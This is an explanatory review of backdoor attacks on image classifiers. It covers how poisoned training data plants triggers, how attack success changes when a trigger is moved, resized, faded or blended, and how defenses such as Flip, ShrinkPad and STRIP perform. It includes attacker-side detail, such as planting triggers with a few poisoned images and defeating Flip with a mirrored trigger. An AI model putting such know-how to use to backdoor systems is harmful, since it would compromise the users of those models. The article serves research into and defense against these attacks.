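# How image-classifier backdoors respond when the trigger is moved, resized, faded or blended

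## What is a backdoor trigger, and how can it be changed?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a set of road signs. Most classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the network's labels agree with those on a large collection of example images.

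A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture, and a label chosen by an attacker, called the target class. The model learns this link from examples the attacker planted in its training data. On ordinary pictures, the model does about as well as one without a backdoor. When a picture contains the trigger, the backdoor fires and the model gives the target class, whatever else the picture shows.

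The risk comes from how people obtain classifiers. Training is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or start from a downloaded model, and the training images often come from sources that nobody has checked.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, without directly editing the model's weights. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the basic method in *BadNets* and first tested it on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, put the trigger on each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted, and added them to the training set. They then trained a standard network on the mixture in the usual way, except that they adjusted some training settings when the error did not settle.

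Suppose the training set contains ordinary 7s labeled 7 and 7s stamped with the trigger and labeled 3. The trigger is the only systematic difference between the two groups, so the model has to respond to it to predict both labels.

The simplest trigger that Gu and colleagues used was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, a spot that is dark in every ordinary MNIST image. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. In each case, the network failed to give the false label to at most 0.09% of the test digits with the added pixel. Its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an unpoisoned network with 99.5% accuracy. A buyer who checks only clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free images that a model labels correctly, will therefore not detect the backdoor.

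The same researchers then used photographs of American road signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Each of the three models classified more than 90% of stop signs with its trigger added as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign and photographed it, one of the models classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

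*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a weaker attacker, who doesn't know the model's design or the rest of the training data and can only add some images. Even so, about 50 poisoned photographs in a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 were enough to make the model assign more than 90% of faces with the trigger to the target class.

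The training trigger is the exact pattern added to the poisoned images, including its position, size and opacity. In the single-pixel experiment, it is the same pixel every time. The road-sign stickers fit this definition less strictly because Gu and colleagues scaled each sticker to its sign, so the training images contained the pattern at many sizes.

### The stamping formula

Stamping is the step that combines a trigger with an image to make a triggered image. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, write it as a weighted average:

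triggered image = (1 − α) · image + α · trigger

The weight α is the trigger's opacity. It ranges from 0 to 1 and can differ from pixel to pixel. If a pixel has the value 200, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the trigger is white at that point, then α = 0.2 gives 0.8 · 200 + 0.2 · 255 = 211, a change few people would notice. Setting α = 1 replaces the pixel's value with 255, and setting α = 0 leaves it at 200.

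Stamping a trigger at opacity α shifts each pixel by α times the difference between the trigger's value and the pixel's own. At α = 0.2, a white trigger (value 255) raises a pixel of value 200 by 11, but raises a dark pixel of value 20 by 47. A faint white pattern therefore changes a dark picture much more than a bright one at the same opacity.

The two classic types of trigger use different values of α in this formula. For a patch trigger, α is 1 on a few pixels and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern completely covers a small part of the picture. For a blended trigger, α is small but above zero over a wide area, often the whole picture. Chen and colleagues blended in a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise. They also pasted opaque glasses onto faces, and wrote one formula for both cases, in which some regions of the trigger are transparent and the rest have opacity α. *Variance-Based Defense Against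 Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses an equivalent formula, with a mask for the pixels the trigger covers and a single blending factor for all of them.

The word "blended" can describe a small patch as well as a pattern across the whole image. In their "Blended Attack", Li and colleagues apply, at an opacity of 0.2, the same 3×3 square that they use as a patch trigger.

| Trigger | Pixels it covers | Opacity on those pixels |
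|---|---|---|
| Opaque square (Li and colleagues) | 9 of 1,024 | 1 |
| Faint square (Li and colleagues) | 9 of 1,024 | 0.2 |
| Random noise (Chen and colleagues) | all | 0.1 or 0.2 in training, 0.1 to 0.5 at test |
| Blended glasses (Chen and colleagues) | the area of the glasses | 0.2 in training, 1 at test |

The last two rows show that an attacker may have good reason to use different opacities in training and at test time. Someone inspecting the training data is less likely to notice a faint pattern, while at test time the attacker may care more about success than concealment.

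Triggers that cover more of the image tend to be harder to see. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, sorts 20 attacks by whether the trigger is local or global and whether a person can see it. All seven local triggers are visible, and 12 of the 13 global ones are not. Some of these attacks do not fit the stamping formula. WaNet, for example, bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern to it. "Position" and "opacity" have no obvious meaning for such triggers.

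### Measuring whether the backdoor fires

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test images from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target class. Images from the target class are excluded because a model without a backdoor would also assign them to that class. If the target class is "deer", for example, a stamped photograph of a deer labelled "deer" is no evidence of a backdoor. The test set of CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of 32×32 colour photographs, has ten classes of equal size, so a perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% if the deer were counted and 0% if they were not. In face recognition with thousands of identities, the difference is almost zero.

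Papers differ on whether to include target-class images when calculating ASR. Li and colleagues leave them out, as does *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), but the formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole test set. The choice hardly matters for an ASR of 99%, but it can obscure the difference between two models at 2% and 9%. Chen and colleagues count a success only if the model also gives the target class a probability above 0.85, which can only lower the ASR.

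Even when images from the target class are left out, the ASR still includes ordinary mistakes that fall into that class. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, tested a backdoored model that sorts faces by age and has "0–2 years" as its target class. The model gave that label to at least 40% of the images even after the trigger was completely removed, though this count may include some true infants. The original model was right only about 55% of the time, and after poisoning nearly all of the errors went to the target class. For a model like this, an ASR of 45% would be very weak evidence that the trigger works.

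A model can have a low ASR and still mislabel triggered images. If the attacker's target label is neither "cat" nor "truck", labeling a triggered cat image "truck" lowers the ASR as much as labeling it "cat". Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly.

### Four changes to a trigger

A trigger variant is the training trigger altered after training, as opposed to a different trigger chosen before training. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained 11,120 backdoored models to compare trigger sizes, positions and colours, among other settings, and scored each model on images poisoned in the same way as its training data. This comparison shows which triggers are easy to plant, but not how a model trained on one version of a trigger responds to another.

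The simplest change is to move the trigger. Li and colleagues draw the smallest box that encloses the pattern and define the trigger's location as the box's bottom right pixel, so moving the trigger changes this location but not the pattern. Even a short move shifts a small patch off most of its original pixels. A 3×3 patch still covers 3 of its 9 original pixels after moving two pixels sideways, but only 1 after moving two pixels diagonally. In general, moving it a pixels across and b pixels down leaves it covering (3 − a)(3 − b) of them, as long as neither a nor b exceeds 3. A larger patch keeps a much greater share, with a 10×10 patch still covering 80 of its 100 original pixels after the same sideways move.

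Overlap measures geometry, though, and doesn't predict what the model will do. If the patch is a chequerboard, moving it one pixel sideways leaves it covering 6 of its 9 original pixels, but with the opposite colour on each. Moving it two pixels leaves it covering only 3 of them, all in their original colours.

The pixels that a resized trigger covers depend on which point of the pattern stays fixed. If the bottom right corner is fixed, a 3×3 patch that grows to 4×4 covers its nine original pixels and seven new ones, while one that shrinks to 2×2 covers four of the original nine. Pasquini and Böhme keep the centre fixed instead. They also point out that resizing a digital image involves interpolation, which computes new pixel values from neighbouring old ones. Resizing a pattern with fine detail therefore also changes its colours to some extent.

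Changing the trigger's opacity changes only α. The shift in each pixel is proportional to α, so halving α from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the pixel of value 200 rise by 5.5 instead of 11.

The fourth change is to the blend, and it applies mainly to patterns that cover the whole image. One can change the blend ratio, meaning the pattern's opacity, or the pattern itself, for instance its colours or contrast. AdapBlend, an attack included in the experiments of *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), deliberately uses different triggers in training and at test time. A pattern that differs too much from the original is no longer a variant of it. When Chen and colleagues stamped faces with an entirely wrong pattern, it didn't cause any of them to receive the target label.

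### Before or after stamping

There are two ways to produce a variant, and they test slightly different things. Pasquini and Böhme alter the trigger before stamping it onto the picture, so the face changes only where the trigger covers it. If the attack success rate (ASR) falls, the cause must be the altered trigger or the part of the face it now covers.

The other way is to stamp the training trigger and then transform the whole picture. Li and colleagues do this with a left-right flip and with ShrinkPad, which shrinks the picture by a few pixels and pads it with black at random to restore its size. Flipping a stamped picture gives the same result as stamping a flipped trigger onto a flipped picture, so the object changes along with the trigger. With ShrinkPad, shrinking a 32×32 picture by four pixels reduces a 3×3 patch to a width of about 2.6 pixels, which mixes its edges with their surroundings,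 and the random padding then moves it. ShrinkPad also degrades the object. In one of Li and colleagues' backdoored models, it lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.6%. A drop in ASR after such a transformation may be partly due to the damaged object, so it is best reported alongside clean accuracy under the same transformation.

Only someone who has the trigger, such as an attacker or a researcher who planted the backdoor, can alter it directly. A user who merely suspects a backdoor has to transform the whole image. A physical trigger such as a sticker also looks different from one photograph to the next, because the camera's distance and angle vary.

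### A puzzle about purified models

Purification means changing the weights of a trained model to remove a backdoor, for example by further training on clean images. The result is called a purified model. Purification usually counts as successful if the ASR is low and clean accuracy falls only slightly. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* counts a defense as successful when the ASR is about zero, and Wu and colleagues also treat a lower ASR as the sign of a better defense.

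In a backdoored model that had not been purified, Li and colleagues found that moving a 3×3 patch trigger by two or three pixels cut its ASR from 100% to below 50%. A purified model with a low ASR has largely stopped responding even to the training trigger in its original place and at full strength. An altered trigger would seem likely to have even less effect, so the reason for testing a purified model with one is not obvious.

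## How far can a trigger be moved, resized or faded before the backdoor stops firing?

Two 2020 studies measured how a backdoor responds to an altered trigger, and one of them found the drop from 100% to below 50% that makes purified models puzzling. Li and colleagues tested a tiny patch on tiny photographs and concluded that backdoors with a fixed trigger are fragile, whereas Pasquini and Böhme tested a larger trigger on a face recognizer and called the attack "somewhat robust". Both teams used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and were then the usual design for image classifiers.

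### A 3×3 patch on small photographs

Li and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10. Their trigger was an opaque 3×3 square of black and grey pixels (values 0 and 128) in the bottom right corner. They added it to a quarter of the training images, a far larger share than the roughly 50 poisoned photographs in 600,000 that were enough for Chen and colleagues.

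During training, they also shifted the images slightly at random, a common way to make a classifier less dependent on where an object appears. They padded each image with four pixels on every side and cut out a random 32×32 window. They stamped the trigger afterwards, so the objects moved between training passes while the trigger stayed on the same nine pixels.

Moving the trigger by two or three pixels on the test images, without changing its pattern, brought the attack success rate below 50%. That distance is less than 10% of the image's width, but between two thirds and all of the patch's width.

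This result is a little surprising because a convolutional network applies the same filters to every part of the image, so a filter that responds to the patch in the corner should also respond to it a few pixels away. Presumably some later part of the network depends on where that response occurs, or on the image border next to it. A short move weakens this backdoor but doesn't necessarily disable it, since an ASR somewhat below 50% would still worry anyone using the model.

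In a second test, Li and colleagues left the patch in place and replaced its grey value of 128 with other values from 0 to 255. Darker values cut the ASR sharply, but brighter ones made no difference. They don't explain this result and say that the exact relation between a trigger's appearance and its success is hard to describe. The contrast inside the patch may matter. Lowering the grey pixels towards 0 turns the patch into a plain black square, while raising them to 255 doubles the difference between its light and dark pixels.

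The ASR stayed at 100% under more moderate colour changes, when the same team randomly shifted the brightness, contrast, hue or saturation of whole images stamped with a black-and-white version of the patch. It also stayed at 100% under random noise, but this is weaker evidence that the trigger is robust, because the strongest noise cut clean accuracy to 36%. When an object is that hard to recognize, little in the image counteracts the trigger.

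### A square trigger on faces

Pasquini and Böhme used a backdoored face recognizer that Liu and colleagues had released with *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018). The recognizer assigns each face to one of 2,622 people. To make it, Liu and colleagues took an existing recognizer, searched for a trigger pattern that suited it, and retrained it on images containing that pattern. They released two backdoored versions, and Pasquini and Böhme chose the one with the higher ASR, which has a square trigger.

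The stamping formula is the same weighted average as before, with α split into two factors:

α = λ · o

Here o is the trigger's opacity at a given pixel, and λ is a blend weight for the whole trigger. Pasquini and Böhme set λ to 0.7 throughout, so the underlying face contributes 30% of a pixel's value even where the trigger is fully opaque (o = 1).

The main test set had 2,622 photographs, one for each person the model was trained to recognize. With the unaltered trigger, the model assigned 89% of them to the target class and recognized 10% correctly. Without a trigger, it recognized about 75%, three percentage points fewer than the original recognizer. A second set had 1,000 faces of people the model was not trained on. For these faces, the attack success rate started close to 100% and generally fell more slowly as the trigger changed, possibly because the model had no correct class to assign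 them to.

Pasquini and Böhme altered the trigger in 18 ways, one at a time and at a range of strengths, before stamping it onto the photographs. Seven of the changes were geometric, five hid part of the trigger, and six affected its colour, sharpness or opacity. For most changes, the ASR fell steadily as the change became stronger, and accuracy rose towards its trigger-free level. The two figures nearly always added up to about 100%, so when an altered trigger failed, the model usually recognized the person correctly instead of picking a third identity.

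### Moving, turning and resizing the square

The results for moving the trigger were less regular than the rest. Moving it towards the centre of the picture raised the ASR, which also had local peaks at the original position and at shifts in multiples of eight pixels.

Pasquini and Böhme suspected that JPEG compression was the cause. They had saved every stamped photograph as a JPEG, a format that divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and compresses each block separately. A trigger that moves by exactly eight pixels keeps the same position relative to the block grid, so compression distorts it in the same way.

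Compression at test time is unlikely to be the main cause of the peaks. When Pasquini and Böhme repeated the tests without the final compression step, the ASR usually rose slightly, by about half a percentage point on average. The largest difference was about one point for horizontal and vertical moves and just under two for diagonal moves, so any peak more than about two points high would still appear without the compression. Pasquini and Böhme themselves conclude only that the backdoor does not depend on compression marks along the trigger's edge.

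Another possible cause, which they did not test, is the pooling layers in convolutional networks. Each one typically halves the resolution of the image, so after three of them a shift of eight pixels becomes a shift of exactly one cell. A shift of five pixels falls between two cells and changes the pattern that later layers receive.

Shrinking the trigger lowered the attack success rate (ASR) much more than enlarging it did. This may be partly because a shrunken trigger covers fewer of the original pixels. With the centre fixed, a square shrunk to half its width covers a quarter of them, while an enlarged square still covers them all, although with a stretched pattern. Rotating the trigger or slanting it sideways (shearing) lowered the ASR about equally in either direction.

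### Hiding parts of the square

Pasquini and Böhme found that removing the outer edge or the bottom right of the trigger weakened it about as much as removing the same number of pixels at random. Removing the centre or the upper left weakened it much more.

They suggest that the upper left may matter because of what it covers in the photograph. If so, the difference depends partly on the pictures. Results from the second model they tested, the age classifier, are partly consistent with this. Its trigger was also a square but had a different pattern, and all the ways of hiding it had much the same effect for the same number of pixels. Researchers therefore have to measure which parts of a trigger matter most for each model.

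### Fading and recolouring the square

Raising the trigger's opacity or contrast increased the ASR. The opacity result fits Chen and colleagues' approach of training with faint glasses and testing with opaque ones. Lowering the opacity reduced the ASR, as did fading the trigger's colours to grey or smoothing it with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Changes in sharpness made almost no difference. Pasquini and Böhme speculate that the network's filters cancel them out, since sharpening is also a simple filter.

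Pasquini and Böhme found that making the whole trigger brighter or darker lowered the ASR by similar amounts. Brightening did not lower it in the CIFAR-10 test, but there Li and colleagues brightened only the grey pixels and left the black ones black, which increased the contrast within the patch. In both studies, more contrast was harmless or helpful to the attacker. Contrast is a plausible explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, but not an established one, because brightening only the grey pixels also raised the patch's average brightness.

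### The ASR that remains without a trigger

Pasquini and Böhme used an ASR of 50% as the threshold for calling an attack seriously weakened. How much weakening that represents depends on the model's ASR with no trigger.

Pasquini and Böhme also tested the backdoored face recognizer on photographs without the trigger. They divided the photographs into three groups by whether the trigger's usual area was clear of the face, touched its edge, or touched its edge and covered part of the mouth. The model assigned 32% of the first group to the target class, 3% of the second and 6% of the third. The original recognizer, which had no backdoor, assigned almost none of the photographs to that class.

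The first group seems to consist largely of small faces, and the original recognizer identified only 54% of them correctly, compared with 97% or 98% in the other groups. Poisoning turned many of these existing errors into misclassifications as the target class. The low initial accuracy also makes it hard to interpret the finding that the attack worked best on faces that the trigger didn't overlap. The lack of overlap may have helped the attack, but it may also have worked better because the model already recognized these faces poorly.

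Since the backdoored model was right on about 75% of all photographs but only 48% of the first group, that group must make up roughly four in ten. This puts the ASR without a trigger at about 16%. One can then calculate how much of the trigger's own effect is left after a change:

remaining effect = (ASR after the change − ASR without trigger) / (baseline ASR − ASR without trigger)

At an ASR of 50%, the face recognizer's trigger retains (50 − 16) / (89 − 16), or about 47%, of its effect.

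The age model had an ASR of at least 40% without its trigger and below 85% with the unaltered trigger, so the trigger added at most 45 percentage points. At the same threshold, an ASR of 50%, only about (50 − 40) / (85 − 40), or 22%, of the trigger's effect would remain. The age model's curves also looked flatter than the face recognizer's because its ASR could not fall as far. A reader who looked only at the ASR could therefore mistake an inaccurate model for a robust backdoor.

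The age model otherwise behaved much like the face recognizer, and its ASR mostly declined steadily. However, moving the trigger towards the centre did not raise the ASR, so the increase seen in the face recognizer is probably specific to that model or its photographs.

### Printed triggers

To test whether these results hold for physical triggers, Pasquini and Böhme printed the face recognizer's trigger and mounted it on a stiff backing with a handle. Eight volunteers, in different places with different lighting, held it next to their faces in front of a webcam. The program first took a picture without the trigger, and the researchers later inserted digital versions into it. The program then displayed a red frame on the screen, and the volunteers held the printed trigger so that it filled the frame. Each printed trigger therefore had a digital version with the same position, size and angle.

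The printed and digital triggers had similar success rates when the researchers rotated, resized or moved them. The model was generally less confident about the printed ones, though this varied from person to person. The gap in confidence appeared for one volunteer even with the trigger in its original position, but for another only once the change to the trigger reached medium strength.

In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Li, Zhai and colleagues printed CIFAR-10 images that already contained a small patch as the trigger, then photographed them from nearby and from farther away. The ordinary backdoor did not fire on any of the examples they show.

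In the webcam test, the red frame controlled the trigger's position and size, so the test mainly measured the effect of printing, lighting and the camera. In the photographs of printed images, the trigger's position and size changed with the camera's distance. A small patch that stops working when moved a few pixels would probably fail under these conditions. The webcam test had only eight participants and the photograph test used only a handful of pictures, so both are weak evidence of how often a printed trigger would work in practice.

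### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The conclusions differ partly because the teams used different standards. Pasquini and Böhme called the attack somewhat robust because they found no visually imperceptible change that pushed the ASR below 50%. A three-pixel move pushed it below 50% in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but that move was probably perceptible. Three pixels in a 32-pixel-wide image correspond to 21 pixels in a 224-pixel-wide image, the size of the photographs in the age test. Both findings can therefore be true. Pasquini and Böhme also report that misplacing or partly hiding the trigger limits the attack most, which agrees with the other study's finding that position matters.

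The experiments also differed in almost every part of their design:

| | CIFAR-10 classifiers | Face recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 32×32 | probably 224×224 |
| Trigger | plain 3×3 square | square pattern derived from the original model |
| Share of the image covered | 0.9% | probably 4% to 10% |
| Opacity | 1 | 0.7 |
| Training | full training run, a quarter of the images poisoned | existing model, retrained on added triggered images |
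| Position in training | fixed | fixed |
| Baseline ASR | 100% | 89% |

The 4% to 10% range comes from Abad and colleagues, who list triggers covering 4%, 7% and 10% of the image for an attack by Liu and colleagues that is apparently the same one. In a 224×224 photograph, a square trigger of that size would be 45 to 71 pixels wide. If it moved three pixels sideways, it would still cover at least 93% of its original area, while the 3×3 patch would cover none of its own.

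Image size explains only part of this gap. If the larger square moved 21 pixels, the same fraction of the picture's width as three pixels in CIFAR-10, it would still cover between 53% and 70% of its original area, because it is also larger relative to the picture. Overlap is only a rough guide to whether a backdoor fires, as the chequerboard example showed, but here the difference in overlap matches the direction of the gap.

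The trigger's design probably matters too. Liu and colleagues derived their pattern from the network they attacked, so the network may respond strongly to many parts of it. Pasquini and Böhme also picked the stronger of two models. Both choices probably make the backdoor look more robust than a typical one. Opacity does not easily explain the difference, because the face trigger was fainter than the CIFAR-10 patch, and in their own tests a fainter trigger did worse.

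The trigger's position was fixed during training in both cases, so variation in position cannot explain the difference either. Other training choices might explain it, such as the share of poisoned images or retraining an existing model.

In *BELT*, however, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that an ordinary backdoor with a 6×6 patch on a small image could still fire after nearly the largest possible changes to the patch's pixel values, as long as the patch stayed in place. They searched for the changes the backdoor tolerates best, so this does not contradict the finding that darkening the grey pixels of a 3×3 patch weakens a backdoor. But it does show that such a backdoor can respond to more than an exact copy of its trigger.

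Neither study varied image size, patch size and trigger design one at a time, so the effect of each remains unknown. A fairly simple experiment would be to train the same network on patches of several widths and plot the ASR against the distance moved, once in pixels and once in patch widths. If the curves coincided only when distance was measured in patch widths, patch size would explain most of the difference.

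### Later evidence and vision transformers

Later comparisons of trigger size and opacity mostly measure how well a model learns a given trigger, rather than how it responds when that trigger is changed after training. *TrojanZoo* (2020), an evaluation of many backdoor attacks, found that success depended on the trigger's transparency but hardly on its size. However, a single-pixel trigger at 30% transparency failed for every attack on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These comparisons, like those of Abad and colleagues, apparently used the same trigger in training and at test time. The results are therefore compatible with the face trigger working less well when shrunk, because a small trigger can work well if the model learned it at that size, even though a large trigger works badly when shrunk after training.

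*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats tolerance of small changes as a standard assumption, because any backdoor intended for realistic use has to survive operations such as compression and resizing. That reasonably describes what an attacker wants, but it is not a measurement. The 3×3 patch shows that an attack with a perfect ASR in the laboratory may tolerate little movement.

Both 2020 studies also predate the wide use of vision transformers, which cut an image into square tiles, called tokens, and process the relations between them. These models may respond differently when the trigger moves, because a patch changes one token while it stays inside a tile but two when it crosses a border. The ASR might then fall in steps rather than smoothly, though this is a guess.

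The only relevant test found is in *Megatron* (2024), which describes an attack designed for vision transformers. The attack's ASR fell as the trigger moved away from its training position, but stayed at 85% or more over an area of six tokens, much larger than the trigger. This suggests that a backdoor in a transformer can still fire when the trigger is moved considerably. It is weak evidence about ordinary patch triggers, because the attack is specialized. No position, size or opacity curves were found for ordinary patches on vision transformers, nor was any repetition of the 18 face-trigger tests on a newer network.

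## Can transforming the input protect a backdoored classifier?

If a backdoor stops firing when its trigger moves a few pixels, users might block it by slightly changing every picture before passing it to the model. This is usually called an input-transformation defense. Users don't have to know what the trigger looks like or whether the model has a backdoor. They also don't need access to the weights, so even customers who can only send pictures to someone else's model can use it.

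Transforming the input doesn't change the model's weights, so the backdoor remains and only the images that are transformed are protected. One of the models below has an ASR of 1.6% with the transformation and 100% without it.

### Flip and ShrinkPad

Li and colleagues tested two transformations on their backdoored CIFAR-10 models. One of them, Flip, mirrors the picture from left to right. This moves a 3×3 patch from the bottom right corner to the bottom left, 29 pixels away, but a mirrored deer or truck is still easy to recognize.

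ShrinkPad, which shrinks the picture and pads it with black, works as follows on a 32×32 picture with a shrinking size of four pixels (ShrinkPad-4):

1. Shrink the picture to 28×28 pixels, which makes a three-pixel patch about 2.6 pixels wide and blurs its edges.
2. Choose at random how many of the four missing columns to add on the left (zero to four), and put the rest on the right. Do the same for the four missing rows at the top and bottom.
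3. Fill the added rows and columns with black and pass the result to the model.

There are 5 · 5 = 25 possible placements. The picture's bottom right corner stays where it was only when all the padding is at the top and on the left, which is one placement. In 21 of the 25, the patch moves at least two pixels up or to the left, which is about the distance at which the ASR fell below 50% when the same team moved the patch directly.

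The results for the VGG-19 network were as follows (all figures in percent):

| Transformation | Clean accuracy (opaque-patch model) | ASR, opaque patch | ASR, faint patch | ASR, symmetrical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 100 | 100 | 95.6 |
| Flip | 91.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 95.7 |
| ShrinkPad-2 | not given | 22.7 | 40.8 | 67.1 |
| ShrinkPad-4 | 87.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

The 1.6% that remains after ShrinkPad-4 probably has little to do with the trigger. At a clean accuracy of 87.6%, the model mislabels 12.4% of ordinary pictures. If these errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.4% of pictures would get the target label by mistake:

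expected ASR from ordinary errors ≈ (1 − clean accuracy) / (number of classes − 1)

The same estimate for Flip is 1.0%, and the measured rate is 1.1%. The estimate is only a rough guide because errors can concentrate in the target class, as they did in the age classifier that Pasquini and Böhme tested.

This also suggests that ShrinkPad-4 works partly by shrinking the patch and blurring its edges, not only by moving it. If all 25 placements are equally likely, a backdoor that always fired in the one that keeps the patch in its corner would give an ASR of about 5%. Shrinking and blurring therefore seem to stop the backdoor in most cases even when the patch stays in its corner.

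Shrinking by only two pixels is much less reliable. The shrunken image can then be placed in nine positions, and in four of them the patch moves by at most one pixel in each direction. The opaque patch still had an ASR of 22.7% on VGG-19 and 14.9% on ResNet-34.

Flip did nothing against the symmetrical trigger, because mirroring leaves it unchanged. This trigger came from a label-consistent attack, in which the attacker stamps only training images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct.

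Flip is also unsuitable for pictures whose meaning depends on direction, such as handwritten digits or a road sign with an arrow to the right. An attacker who knows that the user flips every picture can get around the defense without changing the model. The attacker stamps a mirrored trigger in the bottom left corner, and the flip turns it back into the training trigger in its original position. ShrinkPad's random padding makes this harder, though attackers can also train a model to tolerate such transformations.

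Li and colleagues also found that the pixels that most affected the label in stamped pictures were mainly the trigger's, but after ShrinkPad-4 they were mainly the object's. In a comparison of 100 pictures, the parts of the network that mattered most for the label were also similar for transformed stamped pictures and clean ones. This fits the idea that the backdoor is still in the network but the altered trigger no longer activates it.

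### Triggers that survive ShrinkPad

ShrinkPad did less well against a trigger computed from a network. Li and colleagues tested another backdoor whose trigger was a universal perturbation, a noise pattern designed to make an unpoisoned model mislabel almost any picture. ShrinkPad-4 left an ASR of 12.4% on VGG-19, well above the roughly 1.7% that ordinary errors would explain, and 6.2% on ResNet-34. Flip left 3.6% on VGG-19 and 0.7% on ResNet-34.

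Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test in *DeepSweep*, with less favourable results. They tried 71 image transformations, including rotations, compression, blurring and added noise, on three backdoored models. They kept only the transformations that left clean accuracy above 70% on every model, and ranked them by how far they lowered the attack success rate (ASR). They calculated each figure from 200 images.

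Without a transformation, the average ASR was 98.8%. The best single transformation, a random combination of shifting, rotating and rescaling, lowered it only to 58.3%. A transformation similar to ShrinkPad, which shrinks each picture to between 80% and 100% of its size and then pads it, lowered the average to 73.8%. With that transformation, the ASR was 94% for a watermark spread across photographs of celebrities and 62.5% for a small pattern in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 pictures.

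The result for the corner pattern is surprising next to the 1.6% that ShrinkPad-4 achieved against a corner patch. One reason may be that the related method sometimes barely shrinks a picture, which leaves little room to move it. The trigger also differed. DeepSweep computed the pattern with a method borrowed from adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes designed to mislead a model, and then chose as the target class whatever label an unpoisoned network gave to the pattern alone. A network that already links a pattern with the target class may depend less on the pattern's exact position.

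Applying the six best transformations together lowered the ASR to a satisfactory level for only one of the three attacks. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained each backdoored model for five more passes over 10,000 transformed clean pictures, then applied three transformations to every incoming picture. This reduced the ASR to very small values for all three attacks. But the extra training changes the weights, so the success is partly due to purification and is weak evidence of how well transformations work alone.

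*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) retested ShrinkPad on newly trained ResNet-50 models. For an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad reduced the ASR from 97% to 7%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 91% to 70%. For a blended trigger, the ASR again fell to 7%, but clean accuracy dropped from 91% to 42%, which left the classifier of little use. By the estimate above, ordinary errors alone could account for 6.5 percentage points of the remaining ASR in the blended case, so the backdoor may have had almost no remaining effect.

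On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the attack success rate with ShrinkPad was still 76% for a trigger that imitates a physical object and 78% for a label-consistent attack.

These figures are hard to compare with the 2020 ones. In the 2026 test, the researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 224×224 pixels and did not report how much ShrinkPad then shrank them. Shrinking by four pixels would be a far smaller change at that size. With ShrinkPad, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures also ranged from 42% to 86% depending on the attack, which is odd for one transformation applied to the same pictures. More generally, Abad and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers evaluate backdoor defenses in such different ways that fair comparison is hard.

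### Detecting triggers that are too robust

Several detectors rely on the opposite observation, that a trigger can keep working after the picture is changed. They alter the incoming picture so much that the model's prediction should become uncertain, and treat a label that stays the same as a sign of a trigger. Like ShrinkPad, they leave the weights alone, but they don't try to recover the correct label, so the user has to reject a flagged picture or have a person check it.

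*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) mixes the incoming picture with other pictures. Mixing a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3 or a 0 makes it hard to read, and the model's predictions vary. If the 8 also carries a trigger for the target class 7, the model predicts 7 each time.

The user mixes the incoming picture with, for example, 100 clean ones, one at a time. For each mixture, the model gives a probability pᵢ for every class i, and the user calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

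entropy = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one class, 1 if it splits the probability evenly between two, and about 3.3 if it spreads it evenly across all ten. STRIP's score is the average entropy over all the mixtures, and a low score suggests a trigger.

The user needs only clean pictures to choose a threshold. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean pictures had an average score of 0.97, and a threshold of 0.28 would wrongly reject about 1% of them. The highest score among 2,000 stamped pictures was below 0.00000001, so the two groups were easy to separate.

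With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean pictures, STRIP missed none of the stamped pictures in the main tests on CIFAR-10 and German road signs. On MNIST it missed none of the pictures stamped with a heart but 1.85% of those stamped with a small square. The paper's main claim, that STRIP misses less than 1% of stamped pictures, is therefore true on average but not for every trigger.

The formula may help explain why MNIST was harder. It measures how uncertain each prediction is, not whether the label changes between mixtures. If the model labels one mixture "5" and the next "3", each with high confidence, both have low entropy. Clean MNIST pictures had an average score of only about 0.2, which left little room for stamped pictures to score lower.

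STRIP also worked against faint and large triggers. Gao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on triggers with opacities from 0.5 down to 0.1. At an opacity of 0.1, STRIP missed 0.1% of pictures with the trigger while rejecting 0.5% of clean ones. It also separated all the tested clean pictures from those with a Hello Kitty pattern blended over the whole image at an opacity of 0.3.

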